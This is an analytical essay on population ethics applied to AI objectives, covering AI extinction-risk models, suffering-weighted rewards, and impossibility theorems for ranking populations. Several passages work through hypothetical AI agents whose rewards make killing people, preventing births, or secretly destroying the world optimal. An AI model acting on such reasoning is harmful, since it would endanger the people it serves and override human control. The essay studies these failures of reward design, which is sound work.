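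The philosopher John Broome has raised the worry that a small chance of catastrophe may account for much of the expected harm from climate change, and that the loss of future people may account for much of what makes a catastrophe bad. If so, the value of those people affects how much to spend on cutting emissions today. The two rules could still agree, since a catastrophe would also make survivors worse off, but they need not justify similar amounts of spending. The case made by Arrhenius and colleagues is reasonable when applied to ordinary emissions cuts, but much weaker for policies that change birth rates or the risk of extinction.

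### Growth against the risk of extinction

Extinction is central to Jones's model of advanced AI. Society can run a powerful AI for T years. Each year raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Extinction scores 0, so the planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT).

One more year of AI brings growth worth a fraction g of consumption and carries a probability δ of losing lives worth v years of consumption. The planner should keep going as long as g is greater than δv. The number of people cancels out because everyone gains from the growth and everyone faces the risk. The condition still depends on the constant in the utility formula, which determines v.

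Jones sets g at 10% and tries two values of δ, which he calls "completely made up". At δ = 2%, the AI should never run, because v starts at 6 and 2% × 6 is more than 10%. At δ = 1%, it should run until v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises slowly, so the AI runs for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three. With s = 2, the AI runs for 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

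These results assume that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. The next table uses the same formula with other values for a year of life, still with s = 2 and δ = 1%.

| Value of a year of life today | Constant | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of consumption | 2 | 17.0 | 16% |
| 3 years | 4 | 10.1 | 10% |
| 6 years (Jones) | 7 | 4.5 | 4% |
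| 10 years | 11 | 0 | 0% |

With a constant of 0, utility would be −1/c. Growth and extinction would both raise the score toward 0, so the planner would treat the risk of extinction as a benefit and run the AI forever.

A second model has a single gamble at the start, after which consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. With s = 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI delivered infinite consumption at once, the limit would rise only to 7.1%, because the constant caps everyone's score at 7 and an average American already scores 7 − 1 = 6.

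The limit rises to 29% if the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so the ceiling on utility doesn't limit their value. But the model follows the total rule, and the death rate affects it only through population growth, which is births minus deaths. Raising the birth rate by half a percentage point would have the same effect as halving the death rate. The planner would therefore accept a 29% chance of killing everyone alive in return for more births, even if nobody lived longer.

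Jones gives another example, without discounting, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their life expectancy doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. Doubling the number of births would justify the same risk. If the planner instead maximized the average welfare of those alive at each moment, neither change would justify any risk unless it also raised consumption.

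Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), uses a narrower objective, based on what living people would pay for their own safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the scenarios considered, this justifies spending at least 1% of national output each year, even with no value placed on future generations. The planner then needs no constant for people who don't yet exist. Both papers assume, rather than derive, that a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans, as noted in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025).

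### An AI that maximizes total or average welfare

In Jones's models, humans decide whether to use the AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first released in March 2025, also ask what an AI would do once it made society's decisions itself. They compare two goals, both summed over time:

- Total welfare: e^(−ρt) × N × u(C) × M
- Average welfare: e^(−ρt) × u(C) × M

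Here N is the number of people, C is human consumption and M is the probability that humanity has survived until time t. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the first goal leads to the largest possible population, whose lives are barely worth living. The second gives the AI a reason to keep the population small, which "could mean anything from birth control policies to outright killing".

They argue for these conclusions in words rather than deriving them from the model. In their equations, the population grows at a fixed rate and the AI chooses only how much people consume. Deriving the conclusions would require a model in which the AI also chooses the population size N, and consumption is divided among the people alive. With a fixed amount to share, the average rule does favour the smallest possible population, but the total rule stops adding people earlier than they suggest. With their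 utility formula and s = 1.5, the total rule favours a population in which everyone consumes 2.25 times the subsistence level and has a third of the highest possible utility. An AI that could keep expanding production might create far more people, but it would have no reason to make them poorer than that.

With steady population growth, the total rule is equivalent to the average rule with a lower discount rate. For example, if the population grows by 1% a year, a total-rule planner who discounts at 4% makes the same choices as an average-rule planner who discounts at 3%. The paper therefore uses one set of tables for both rules, so its simulations don't compare them either.

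What the simulations do calculate is how much risk a planner should accept. Let W₀ be welfare without an AI takeover, with growth of 1.75% a year, and W₁ welfare under a well-behaved AI, with growth of, say, 30%. If the AI might instead kill everyone at once, for a score of 0, the highest acceptable probability is

p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

A larger constant in the utility formula raises W₀ and W₁ by the same amount, which brings their ratio closer to 1 and lowers p. Growiec and Prettner use the variant with −1 in the numerator and define one unit of consumption as subsistence, the level below which people die, so life at subsistence scores the same as death. Their published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which would put subsistence at about $1 a year if people now consume $47,000 a year.

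With s = 1.5, such a person already has 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even explosive growth can add little. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration. The table shows the published limits for a 3% discount rate and the limits the same formula gives if a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| Curvature (s) | Acceptable risk, as published | Acceptable risk, with Jones's value of life |
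|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%. The planner accepts less risk at higher curvatures in both columns, so that finding doesn't depend on the zero point, but the claim that almost no risk is acceptable does depend on it. Growiec and Prettner cite heads of AI companies who put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25%. That whole range is far above 0.28%, while 16% falls in the middle of it.

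Other recent work questions who and what the planner should count. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the welfare function has an "identity parameter" between 0 and 1 for how far AI systems count as humanity's successors. Resources that AI systems divert to their own ends are a loss when the parameter is 0 but can add to welfare when it is 1. The paper doesn't set a value for the parameter. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that an objective stated only as consumption, total utility or survival says too little about what a good life would contain. If the planner also counted AI systems, it couldn't use consumption or payments for safety to set their neutral level, because an AI system doesn't eat and may not mind being switched off.

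## Rewards that count suffering more than happiness

Once a modeller has fixed the zero point, the economic formulas let ten units of happiness for one person make up for ten units of suffering for another. The philosopher Karl Popper thought suffering more urgent than happiness, and proposed replacing the demand for the greatest happiness with a demand for the least avoidable suffering. *Negative utilitarianism* judges acts by suffering alone, so the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.

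R. N. Smart raised what is now the standard objection in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Suppose a ruler has a weapon that would kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Some people alive today are bound to suffer before they die naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought this plainly wicked, and noted that ordinary utilitarians can explain why, since the weapon would also destroy a great deal of happiness. Negative utilitarianism also implies that a painless murder benefits the victim, and so does a slightly painful one, because a stab in the back hurts less than a lifetime of toothache and illness. A state worried about the resulting grief and disorder could license such killings.

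### One formula for the whole family

Let H be the total of everyone's positive welfare and S the total of everyone's negative welfare, written as a positive amount. A whole family of rewards then has the form

reward = H − kS,

where k is the *suffering weight*. With k = 1 this is the total rule, and with k = 3 a unit of suffering cancels three units of happiness. Strict negative utilitarianism drops H and leaves a reward of −S.

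Suppose an agent can create a person who has a 0.9 chance of a life worth +10 and a 0.1 chance of a life worth −10. The expected change in reward is

0.9 × 10 − k × 0.1 × 10 = 9 − k,

so creating the person pays only while k is below 9. If the chance of a good life were 0.99, the limit would be 99.

A populated world beats an empty one, which scores 0 in this formula, only if H is greater than kS. A world with 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering therefore beats an empty one whenever k is below 1,000. Any world that contains suffering scores below zero if k is large enough. If only suffering counts, every such world scores below zero, and a populated world can at best tie with an empty one by containing no suffering.

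A designer can build this reward without having heard of negative utilitarianism. A household robot that loses a point whenever a resident is hungry, hurt or upset, and never gains points, scores best in a house without residents. Each extra resident can lower its score but never raise it. The agents that sought their own death under negative rewards did so for a similar reason, since each extra time step lowered their total reward.

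A suffering weight also makes the zero point matter when nobody is born or dies. Suppose the agent can raise the first of the three people, at 3, 6 and 8, to 5 by lowering the third to 5. With the zero point at 0, nobody has negative welfare, so k has no effect and the total falls from 17 to 16. With the zero point at 5 and k = 3, the first person's initial shortfall of 2 counts as −6, and the total rises from −2 to 1. In the gamble on a new life, raising the zero point by 1 changes the outcomes to +9 and −11 and lowers the limit on k from 9 to about 7.4.

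The programmer also has to decide whether k applies to a life's net total or to each moment of suffering. Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If the program first nets these to +50, no suffering remains to be weighted, and the life counts as good at any k. If it weights each moment separately, the life scores 60 − 10k, which is negative once k exceeds 6. A reward computed at every time step naturally weights each moment, and under this method Smart's ruler gains by killing happy people.

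### What each position rewards

The table compares five reward functions on two lives. The happy life has 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and the miserable life has 10 of happiness and 60 of suffering. "End" means a painless killing just after birth. The comparison excludes effects on other people, and the weights apply moment by moment.

| Reward | Create happy life | Create miserable life | End happy life | End miserable life |
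|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | +50 | −50 | −50 | +50 |
| Weight of 3 | +30 | −170 | −30 | +170 |
| Weight of 10 | −40 | −590 | +40 | +590 |
| Only suffering counts | −10 | −60 | +10 | +60 |
| Procreation asymmetry | 0 | −50 | −50 | +50 |

Preventing a birth that would otherwise happen has the opposite value to creating the life. If the weight on suffering is finite, ending a life just after it begins therefore has exactly the same value as preventing it. An agent with a weight of 3 protects the happy person, while one with a weight of 10 gains 40 by killing them. Neither weight is safe in itself, because an agent switches from protecting to killing when its weight exceeds the ratio of happiness to suffering in the lives it can affect.

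Some philosophers give suffering *absolute priority*. On this view, an agent compares outcomes by their suffering first and uses happiness only to break ties. It would therefore never create the happy person in the table, even if that life held a million units of happiness. In *The Pinprick Argument* (BLTC Research, 2005), David Pearce discusses the best-known difficulty with this view, which is that if the only suffering left in the world were a single pinprick, it would still be better for the world not to exist. Pearce points out that ordinary utilitarians face a similar case, since in a world whose pleasures and pains balance exactly, one more pinprick would tip the total below zero. But under the total rule almost nothing is at stake in that case, whereas under absolute priority the pinprick outweighs any amount of happiness.

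A defender can reserve the priority for severe suffering, so that a pinprick no longer outweighs any amount of happiness. But the same problem arises with small risks of severe suffering. If each new person has a one-in-a-billion chance of being tortured, each birth adds some expected torture, which no amount of expected happiness can outweigh.

The last row is the *procreation asymmetry*. On this view, if a person's life would be miserable, that is a reason not to create them, but if it would be happy, that is not by itself a reason to create them. *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (McMahan, 2009) states both halves. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the second half in 1973 by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick, 2014) and *A Portable Defense of the Procreation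 Asymmetry* both defend the view.

McMahan, who named the asymmetry in 1981, finds it compelling but very hard to justify. If the happiness in a new life counted for nothing, the 10 units of suffering in the happy life would be a reason against creating it, and having children would need a justification. Under the asymmetry, happiness must therefore cancel suffering within a life, while any surplus is ignored. McMahan calls this ad hoc, because when a person already exists, happiness cancels suffering and the surplus counts too.

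The asymmetry is also difficult to program when a person's future welfare is uncertain. In the earlier gamble, an agent that scores each possible life first gets 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 10 = −1. It would refuse to create anyone who might turn out miserable, however small the chance. An agent that first computes the person's expected welfare gets 9 − 1 = +8, ignores the surplus, and treats the birth as neutral. The second method fits ordinary views about having children much better, but it gives no weight to the 100 miserable people expected from 1,000 such births.

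A program that adds up welfare at each step also rewards the agent for every step of a happy newborn's life, which gives it a reason to create happy people. A deduction at birth, like the one for a lifetime critical level, could cancel this. Subtracting 50 for someone with 50 units of net welfare ahead removes the reason to create the person but not the reason to keep them alive. However, if the deduction matches each child's own prospects, a child with 50 units ahead and a child with 30 both add 0 to the total, so the reward doesn't favor creating the happier child.

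McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, gives an example that makes this indifference hard to accept. A woman has a condition that would leave any child she conceives now with almost no sense of smell, and six weeks of medication would cure her. If she waits, she will have a different child, whose life contains more enjoyment. Most people think she should wait, but an agent that scores both children's lives at 0 would have no reason to advise waiting.

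The paper replies to Christopher Belshaw, who holds that the pleasures of a being without a desire to go on living cannot offset its pains. His view would give a reason to kill babies and many animals for their own sake, even when their pleasures would greatly outweigh their pains. McMahan proposes a milder asymmetry with four reasons, from strongest to weakest: to avoid harming existing people, to avoid creating suffering by creating people, to benefit existing people, and to create people who will have good lives. With invented weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, creating the happy person, who has 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, is worth 60 − 30 = +30. Killing them once they exist removes happiness worth 120 and prevents suffering worth 40, for a net loss of 80. Unlike a single suffering weight, this scheme makes killing worse than not creating, but the program has to keep track of whose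 existence depends on the agent's choice.

McMahan concedes that the milder view may imply a sadistic conclusion, as averaging does. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, a life with 20 units of happiness and 10 of suffering scores −10, though it is worth living. Forty such lives score −400, while one life with 100 units of suffering and no happiness scores −300, so an agent that had to choose between them would create the one miserable person.

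In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer suggests that happiness can make it permissible to create someone without making it required. This avoids treating every birth as wrong because of the suffering it brings. An agent that only maximizes reward cannot distinguish between permissible and required acts in this way, because any positive reward for happiness pushes it toward creating people. The designer would need a separate test for which acts are permissible.

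### Killing everyone in order to replace them

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies to Smart's objection on behalf of negative utilitarians, mainly by arguing that traditional utilitarianism also requires killing everyone in some cases. If an agent could kill all humans and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be even slightly higher, the total rule would favour doing so, even if the humans lived in a paradise without suffering.

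Suppose humanity's future holds 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and its replacements would have 2,000 and 500. Under the total rule, the replacements are better by 1,500 to 990. If only suffering counts, replacing humanity is much worse than leaving it alone, and destroying it without replacement is best. If suffering counts between about 2.04 and 100 times as much as happiness, leaving humanity alone is better than both alternatives. This range exists only because the replacements suffer more than humans do. Otherwise, replacing humanity would be better than leaving it alone at every finite weight.

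The total rule can also recommend destruction without replacement if future welfare would add up to less than zero. Knutsson thinks life on Earth goes very badly overall once animals are counted, and cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, giving them 3 and −8. Whether an agent that summed welfare would gain by breeding more of these chickens or by preventing their births therefore depends on which expert's score it used.

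The argument succeeds against someone whose reason for preferring the total rule is that negative utilitarianism would kill everyone. Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many objections to it have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism, and he looked for new ones that do not. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that his new objections have counterparts too. But a designer who wants an agent that never kills everyone still has reason to distrust both rewards, because they share this defect.

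For killing everyone to be optimal, a negative utilitarian would need only a weapon, while a traditional utilitarian would also need happier successors. Knutsson answers that weapons able to kill everyone are very hard to make. He adds that the most feasible route to extinction is advanced AI, which might spread through space and create far more beings who can suffer, so a negative utilitarian should be wary of it. He judges the two kinds of killing about equally likely to become optimal but does not try to settle the matter.

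Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to make room for happiness, and compares the former to putting down an injured animal or shooting an attacker. These comparisons are weak because most victims of world destruction would be neither in severe pain like the animal nor a threat to others like the attacker.

A more radical defence denies that positive welfare exists. Knutsson reports never having had an experience that felt better than neutral, and describes even major accomplishments as mostly relief. On this view the neutral level is at the top of the scale, so H is always 0 and the total rule and negative utilitarianism are the same rule. The surveys of the neutral point count against this view, since the highest average rating they found for that point was about 6 out of 10. But Knutsson thinks the dispute is partly about what to call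 an experience, and does not expect argument to resolve it.

### Rules against killing

Another reply adds a rule that forbids killing, regardless of what it would achieve. Popper had two other principles, which R. N. Smart summarized as tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart answered that anyone who took the duty to reduce suffering seriously would let it override both principles. In a later chapter also called *Negative utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart took his brother's argument as a reason not to read Popper as a negative utilitarian.

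Socrethics, a website on suffering-focused ethics, describes philosophers who use human rights to limit what anyone may do to reduce suffering. The bioethicist Matti Häyry instead adds a second value, people's need for autonomy. *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator* explains that this should prevent his theory from recommending that some or all people cease to exist.

Whether a rule against killing holds depends on how the designer builds it. Suppose the suffering weight is 10, so that the agent gains 40 by ending or preventing a happy life, and the designer subtracts 1,000 for each killing. The penalty deters the agent from killing one person for a gain of 40. But if that death would also prevent 30 births, the agent gains 31 × 40 = 1,240, which exceeds the penalty. A strict prohibition removes killing from the available actions, so the agent can't kill however large the gain.

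An agent strictly prohibited from killing could still increase its reward by spreading infertility, discouraging people from having children or withholding a rescue. A designer who also prohibited these would have to specify which ordinary policies that affect birth rates remain allowed. The prohibition is a good safeguard against killing, but it protects people equally well under the total rule, so it is no argument for weighting suffering more than happiness.

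Some utilitarians would instead train people to have a firm disposition against killing, because they think such people usually do more good. Knutsson rejects this as a defence of either theory, because under both, killing everyone would still be right whenever it had the best results.

### The suffering that destruction causes

Pearce replies that nobody could end the world painlessly, because planning it or even thinking about it causes distress. A negative utilitarian therefore need not favour ending the world.

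An agent that minimizes suffering will still destroy the world if doing so causes less suffering than would otherwise follow. If a constant level of suffering would otherwise continue forever and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent destroys the world unless doing so causes at least as much suffering as 100 ordinary time steps. An agent that acted secretly and quickly might cause hardly any suffering.

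The possibility of failure makes a better argument. A failed attempt could leave survivors in misery. Suppose continuing as now means 1,000 units of future suffering, an attempt causes 50 units of distress, and a failure adds 2,000 more. If q is the probability of success, the attempt reduces expected suffering only when

1,000q > 50 + 2,000(1 − q),

which requires q to be above about 68%. This restrains a clumsy agent but not a highly capable one.

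Knutsson also considers what would happen after extinction. Without humans, there might be more wild animals and nobody to reduce their suffering. If all sentient life died, it could evolve again. There are also practical reasons to cooperate with people who want the world to continue. On the other hand, extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering through space. These considerations could change an agent's decision, but only through its forecasts. If the agent came to expect that humans would never help wild animals, it would lose one of its reasons for sparing humans.

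### How people weigh happy and unhappy populations

If suffering deserves extra weight, a designer might ask the public how much. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in total. The first had 474 American participants, split into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, as if under torture. On average, they said about 76% of the people would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The other group imagined that everyone alternated between the two states, and said on average that people would have to be happy 75% of the time for the same to be true.

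If a share h of people are happy at level G and the others are unhappy at level −B, the world's total welfare is zero when suffering is given a weight of k = hG / ((1 − h)B). The table applies this formula to the average answers about populations and includes two later experiments. One used a scale from −100 to +100, with 1 as an example of a very mild feeling. In the other, participants were told that the happiness and the suffering were exactly equal in intensity.

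| Happiness and suffering compared | Happy people needed | Implied suffering weight |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love and torture | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Both extreme, on the scale | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Both mild, on the scale | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Both mild, stated to be equally intense | 61.8% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82.0% | 0.05 |
| Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 61.9% | 162 |

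The first four weights assume that the happiness and suffering are equal in size, which participants may have doubted for love and torture. The last two assume that mild means 1 and extreme means 100. With those values, the total rule would require 99% happy people in the fifth row and 1% in the sixth. Participants responded to intensity, but far too little for any single suffering weight to fit their answers. Answers also varied within the experiment that averaged 61.8%. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, which is close to equal weighting.

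Asking people whether they would act can produce much higher weights on suffering. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot by Rozin and Royzman, who asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All refused, and none would have pressed it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. Their answers may reflect a reluctance to harm someone as well as a view about how bad the pain is.

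Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of one million people with neutral welfare, and found no significant extra weight on suffering. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), the average rating was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 and 3.08 for adding someone at −100. These ratings are 1.06 above and 0.92 below the midpoint, and the two distances did not differ by a statistically significant amount. A second experiment, with 369 people, compared an empty world with one that already held ten billion neutral people.

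| World before the addition | Add a happy person | Add an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

These answers are evidence against the procreation asymmetry as a common intuition, since people clearly thought it good to add a happy person. The economist Dean Spears found similar evidence in an earlier survey, where nearly 75% of respondents thought a future child's happiness and suffering both mattered to a couple's decision, and only 15% thought suffering alone did. But Caviola and colleagues asked how good the resulting world would be, while the asymmetry is about reasons to act. Someone could accept the asymmetry and still rate the world with the happy person higher.

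Population size changed the pattern. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilizations that differed tenfold in size, after telling them that neither would suffer from crowding or shortages. A rating above 4 favours the larger civilization.

| Sizes compared | All happy | All unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
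| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants increasingly wanted fewer unhappy people as the numbers grew, but they also stopped wanting more happy ones. Some participants may have worried about crowding despite the instructions, as several comments suggested. The median participant put the ideal size of an unhappy civilization at 100, although it would be 0 under a reward that counted only welfare. Some people may value humanity's survival separately from how well people live.

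Participants also cared about averages. In an experiment with 825 participants, about half compared 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 at +40. They strongly preferred the smaller population, although both totals are 240,000. The other half compared 4,000 people at −60 with 6,000 at −40 and preferred the larger population, where each person suffers less. Only 47% of participants recognized that the totals were equal, but those who answered all the arithmetic questions correctly had the same preferences as the full group. In another experiment, participants even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. The average rule implies this preference, and Parfit used that implication to argue against the rule. Prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total.

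## Objectives that leave the value of an added life uncertain

The people whom Caviola and colleagues surveyed cared about total welfare, average welfare and suffering, and no single rule fits all their answers. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that because of such conflicts, a system that makes high-stakes decisions about lives should not have a single utility function. The argument rests on proofs that no complete ranking of populations satisfies certain short lists of conditions, each of which seems hard to give up. Eckersley's examples include autonomous weapons, software that estimates how dangerous a defendant is, and systems that divide doctors' time and laboratory tests among patients. A system of the last kind affects how long people live, how well they live and how many children they have.

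### Arrhenius's theorem

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who named the sadistic conclusion, proved several of these results. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, considers rankings that depend only on people's welfare, and sets six conditions:

- *Dominance.* If two populations have the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
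- *Addition.* If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- *No extreme priority.* For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with lives barely worth living.
- *No anti-egalitarian conclusion.* An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
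- The ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion.
- The ranking avoids the sadistic conclusion.

Every complete ranking violates at least one of these conditions. The total rule with zero at the neutral level implies the repugnant conclusion, while the average rule and any critical level above neutral imply the sadistic conclusion. Giving suffering absolute priority violates the third condition, because no number of excellent lives can then make up for one slightly bad life.

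Compromises between the total and average rules fail too. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly with population size, such as 1 for one person, 1.9 for two and 2.71 for three. Suppose one person exists, at 100. Adding two people at +1 gives 2.71 × 34, or about 92, and adding one person at −1 gives 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94, so the rule favours adding the unhappy person over adding the two happy ones. The philosopher Theodore Sider described a rule that ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and gives each person less weight than the one before. He rejected it because it can favour an outcome with lower total welfare and much more inequality. With weights of 1 and 0.9, two people at 10 score 19, but one at 18.6 and one at 1 score 19.5.

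### A cycle of four populations

Eckersley also presents a simpler theorem of Arrhenius's, with four conditions:

- *Quality.* Some equal population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living.
- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone better off while adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- *Inequality aversion.* If a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, an equal population of the same size, at a given level in between, is at least as good.
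- *Egalitarian dominance.* An equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

Suppose the first condition holds for ten people at welfare level 100, and lives at level 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living. The table shows four populations and their scores under three rules.

| Population | Members | Total | Average | Critical level of 5 |
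|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 950 |
| B | 10 at 101 and 990 at 1 | 2,000 | 2 | −3,000 |
| C | 1,000 at 2 | 2,000 | 2 | −3,000 |
| D | 1,000 at 3 | 3,000 | 3 | −2,000 |

Going from A to B makes the original ten people better off and adds 990 lives worth living, so B is at least as good as A. C is at least as good as B by inequality aversion. (If 990 badly off people were too few for that condition, a larger number would be enough.) D is better than C because everyone in it is better off. So D is better than A. This contradicts the quality condition, which requires A to be at least as good as D.

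Any utility function gives each population one number, so it has to break the cycle. The total rule does this by ranking D above A, while the average and critical-level rules do it by ranking B below A.

### Why learned values do not escape

Eckersley argues that letting a machine learn its objective from people's choices does not avoid the problem, because supervisors who compare two populations at a time will tend to follow each condition in turn, and their choices will contain the same conflict. If the learned objective is a utility function, it must still violate one of the conditions.

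Suppose 90% of supervisors answer each of the four questions as the conditions require. To predict this, the Bradley-Terry model would have to put the utility of B about 2.2 above that of A, C 2.2 above B, D 2.2 above C, and A 2.2 above D. No utilities can fit this, because the four differences around the loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all four populations the same utility and predicts 50% for every question. If the training data leave out the comparison of A with D, the model fits the other three perfectly and places D about 6.6 above A, so it learns the repugnant conclusion from the supervisors' answers to the other questions.

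In some methods, a machine infers what people want by working with them. Eckersley also worries that these methods may favour the present generation over later ones, because they pool the preferences of people who already exist.

Combining total and average welfare with fixed weights doesn't help much either. Suppose a designer scores a population by its total welfare plus eight billion times its average welfare. The two parts count equally when there are eight billion people. With eight trillion people, the total would count a thousand times as much as the average, so the average would hardly affect the agent's choices.

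The remaining option is to reject one of the conditions. Many philosophers do, and some defend the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a high-stakes system while there is so little agreement about which condition to reject.

### Why at least two comparisons must stay open

Eckersley proposes objectives that leave some questions open. One version is a *partial order*, in which one outcome can be better than another, equally good, or incomparable. A slight improvement to one of two equally good outcomes makes it the better one, but two incomparable outcomes may remain incomparable after such an improvement.

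Eckersley proves that an objective cannot leave only one comparison in the cycle open. Suppose the objective satisfies the conditions on A and B, on B and C, and on C and D. Then B is at least as good as A, C is at least as good as B, and D is better than C. Since the ranking is transitive, D is better than A, so the objective violates the quality condition instead of leaving the comparison of A with D open. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, because the other comparisons together determine the last one.

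If an objective leaves two comparisons open, the cycle splits into two pieces. For example, the objective can rank D above C, and C at least as high as B, without ranking A against either B or D. The proof counts comparisons, so if one condition supplied two of the comparisons in a cycle, both open comparisons could fall under that condition.

Arrhenius conceded that the 2000 theorem needs a complete ranking of populations, but doubted that incomparability was a satisfactory way to avoid its conclusion. If the welfare levels of different people are comparable, it is unclear why a population with excellent lives should be incomparable with one whose lives are barely worth living.

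Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a stronger theorem that holds even if some populations can't be ranked against each other. It also replaces the ban on the repugnant conclusion with something close to a ban on the *very repugnant conclusion*, which even some people who accept the repugnant conclusion might reject. The very repugnant conclusion is that a population combining people in torment with a huge number of lives barely worth living can be better than one with only excellent lives. The total rule implies this: ten people at 100 total 1,000, while ten at −100 and 2,001 at 1 total 1,001.

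The conditions in the 2011 theorem require one population to be at least as good as another, so an objective that leaves the comparison open fails them. Eckersley calls the same situation "uncertain satisfaction". The disagreement is partly about wording, but the two failures, ranking D above A and leaving the comparison open, would affect an agent differently. The first gives the agent a reason to replace the ten excellent lives with the thousand poor ones, while the second gives it no reason either to replace them or to refrain.

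### A range instead of a single critical level

A critical range is one way to produce such gaps. The philosopher John Broome describes an "intuition of neutrality", on which adding a person is often ethically neutral, and not only at one level of welfare. Greaves explains that "neutral" cannot mean "equally good" here. If the world were as good with an extra person at welfare 5 as without them, and also as good with that person at 100 as without them, the world would be no better with the person at 100 than at 5.

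*The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) compares rules under which adding a life at some welfare levels makes the new population incomparable with the old one. The rules rank populations of the same size by total welfare. When the sizes differ, one population is better only if it scores higher at every critical level in a range. The difference between two scores is linear in the critical level, so a program only has to check the two ends of the range.

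With a range from 0 to 5, adding someone at welfare level 6 makes things better and adding someone at −1 makes things worse. Adding someone at 4 changes the score by +4 when measured from 0 and by −1 when measured from 5, so the rule does not rank it. In the earlier cycle, this range leaves two comparisons open, A with B and A with D, which is the minimum that Eckersley's proof allows.

One version of the rule tests whether a population scores at least as high at every level in the range ("≥" in a program), and a second tests whether it scores strictly higher (">"). Bossert and colleagues show that earlier work often treated the two as equivalent, although they coincide only if the range excludes both its ends. If the range includes its upper end of 5, adding a person at exactly 5 is an improvement under the first version and incomparable under the second.

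The *critical set* is the set of welfare levels at which adding a person makes the outcome incomparable with adding nobody. Under mild assumptions, this set provably has no holes. Suppose that adding someone at 1 and adding someone at 3 are both incomparable with adding nobody. If adding someone at 2 were at least as good as adding nobody, adding someone at 3 would be too, because raising a person's welfare never makes things worse. If adding someone at 2 were worse than adding nobody, adding someone at 1 would also be worse. Both cases contradict the supposition, so adding someone at 2 must be incomparable with adding nobody.

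The main objection to a range is that adding a life can make two outcomes incomparable even when people who already exist lose welfare. The table applies a range from 0 to 5 to the three people with welfare levels of 3, 6 and 8.

| What the agent does | Change with critical level 0 | Change with critical level 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the person at 8 to 5 | −3 | −3 | Worse |
| Adds a person at 4 | +4 | −1 | Not ranked |
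| Does both | +1 | −4 | Not ranked |
| Adds five people at 4 and lowers the original three to 0 | +3 | −22 | Not ranked |

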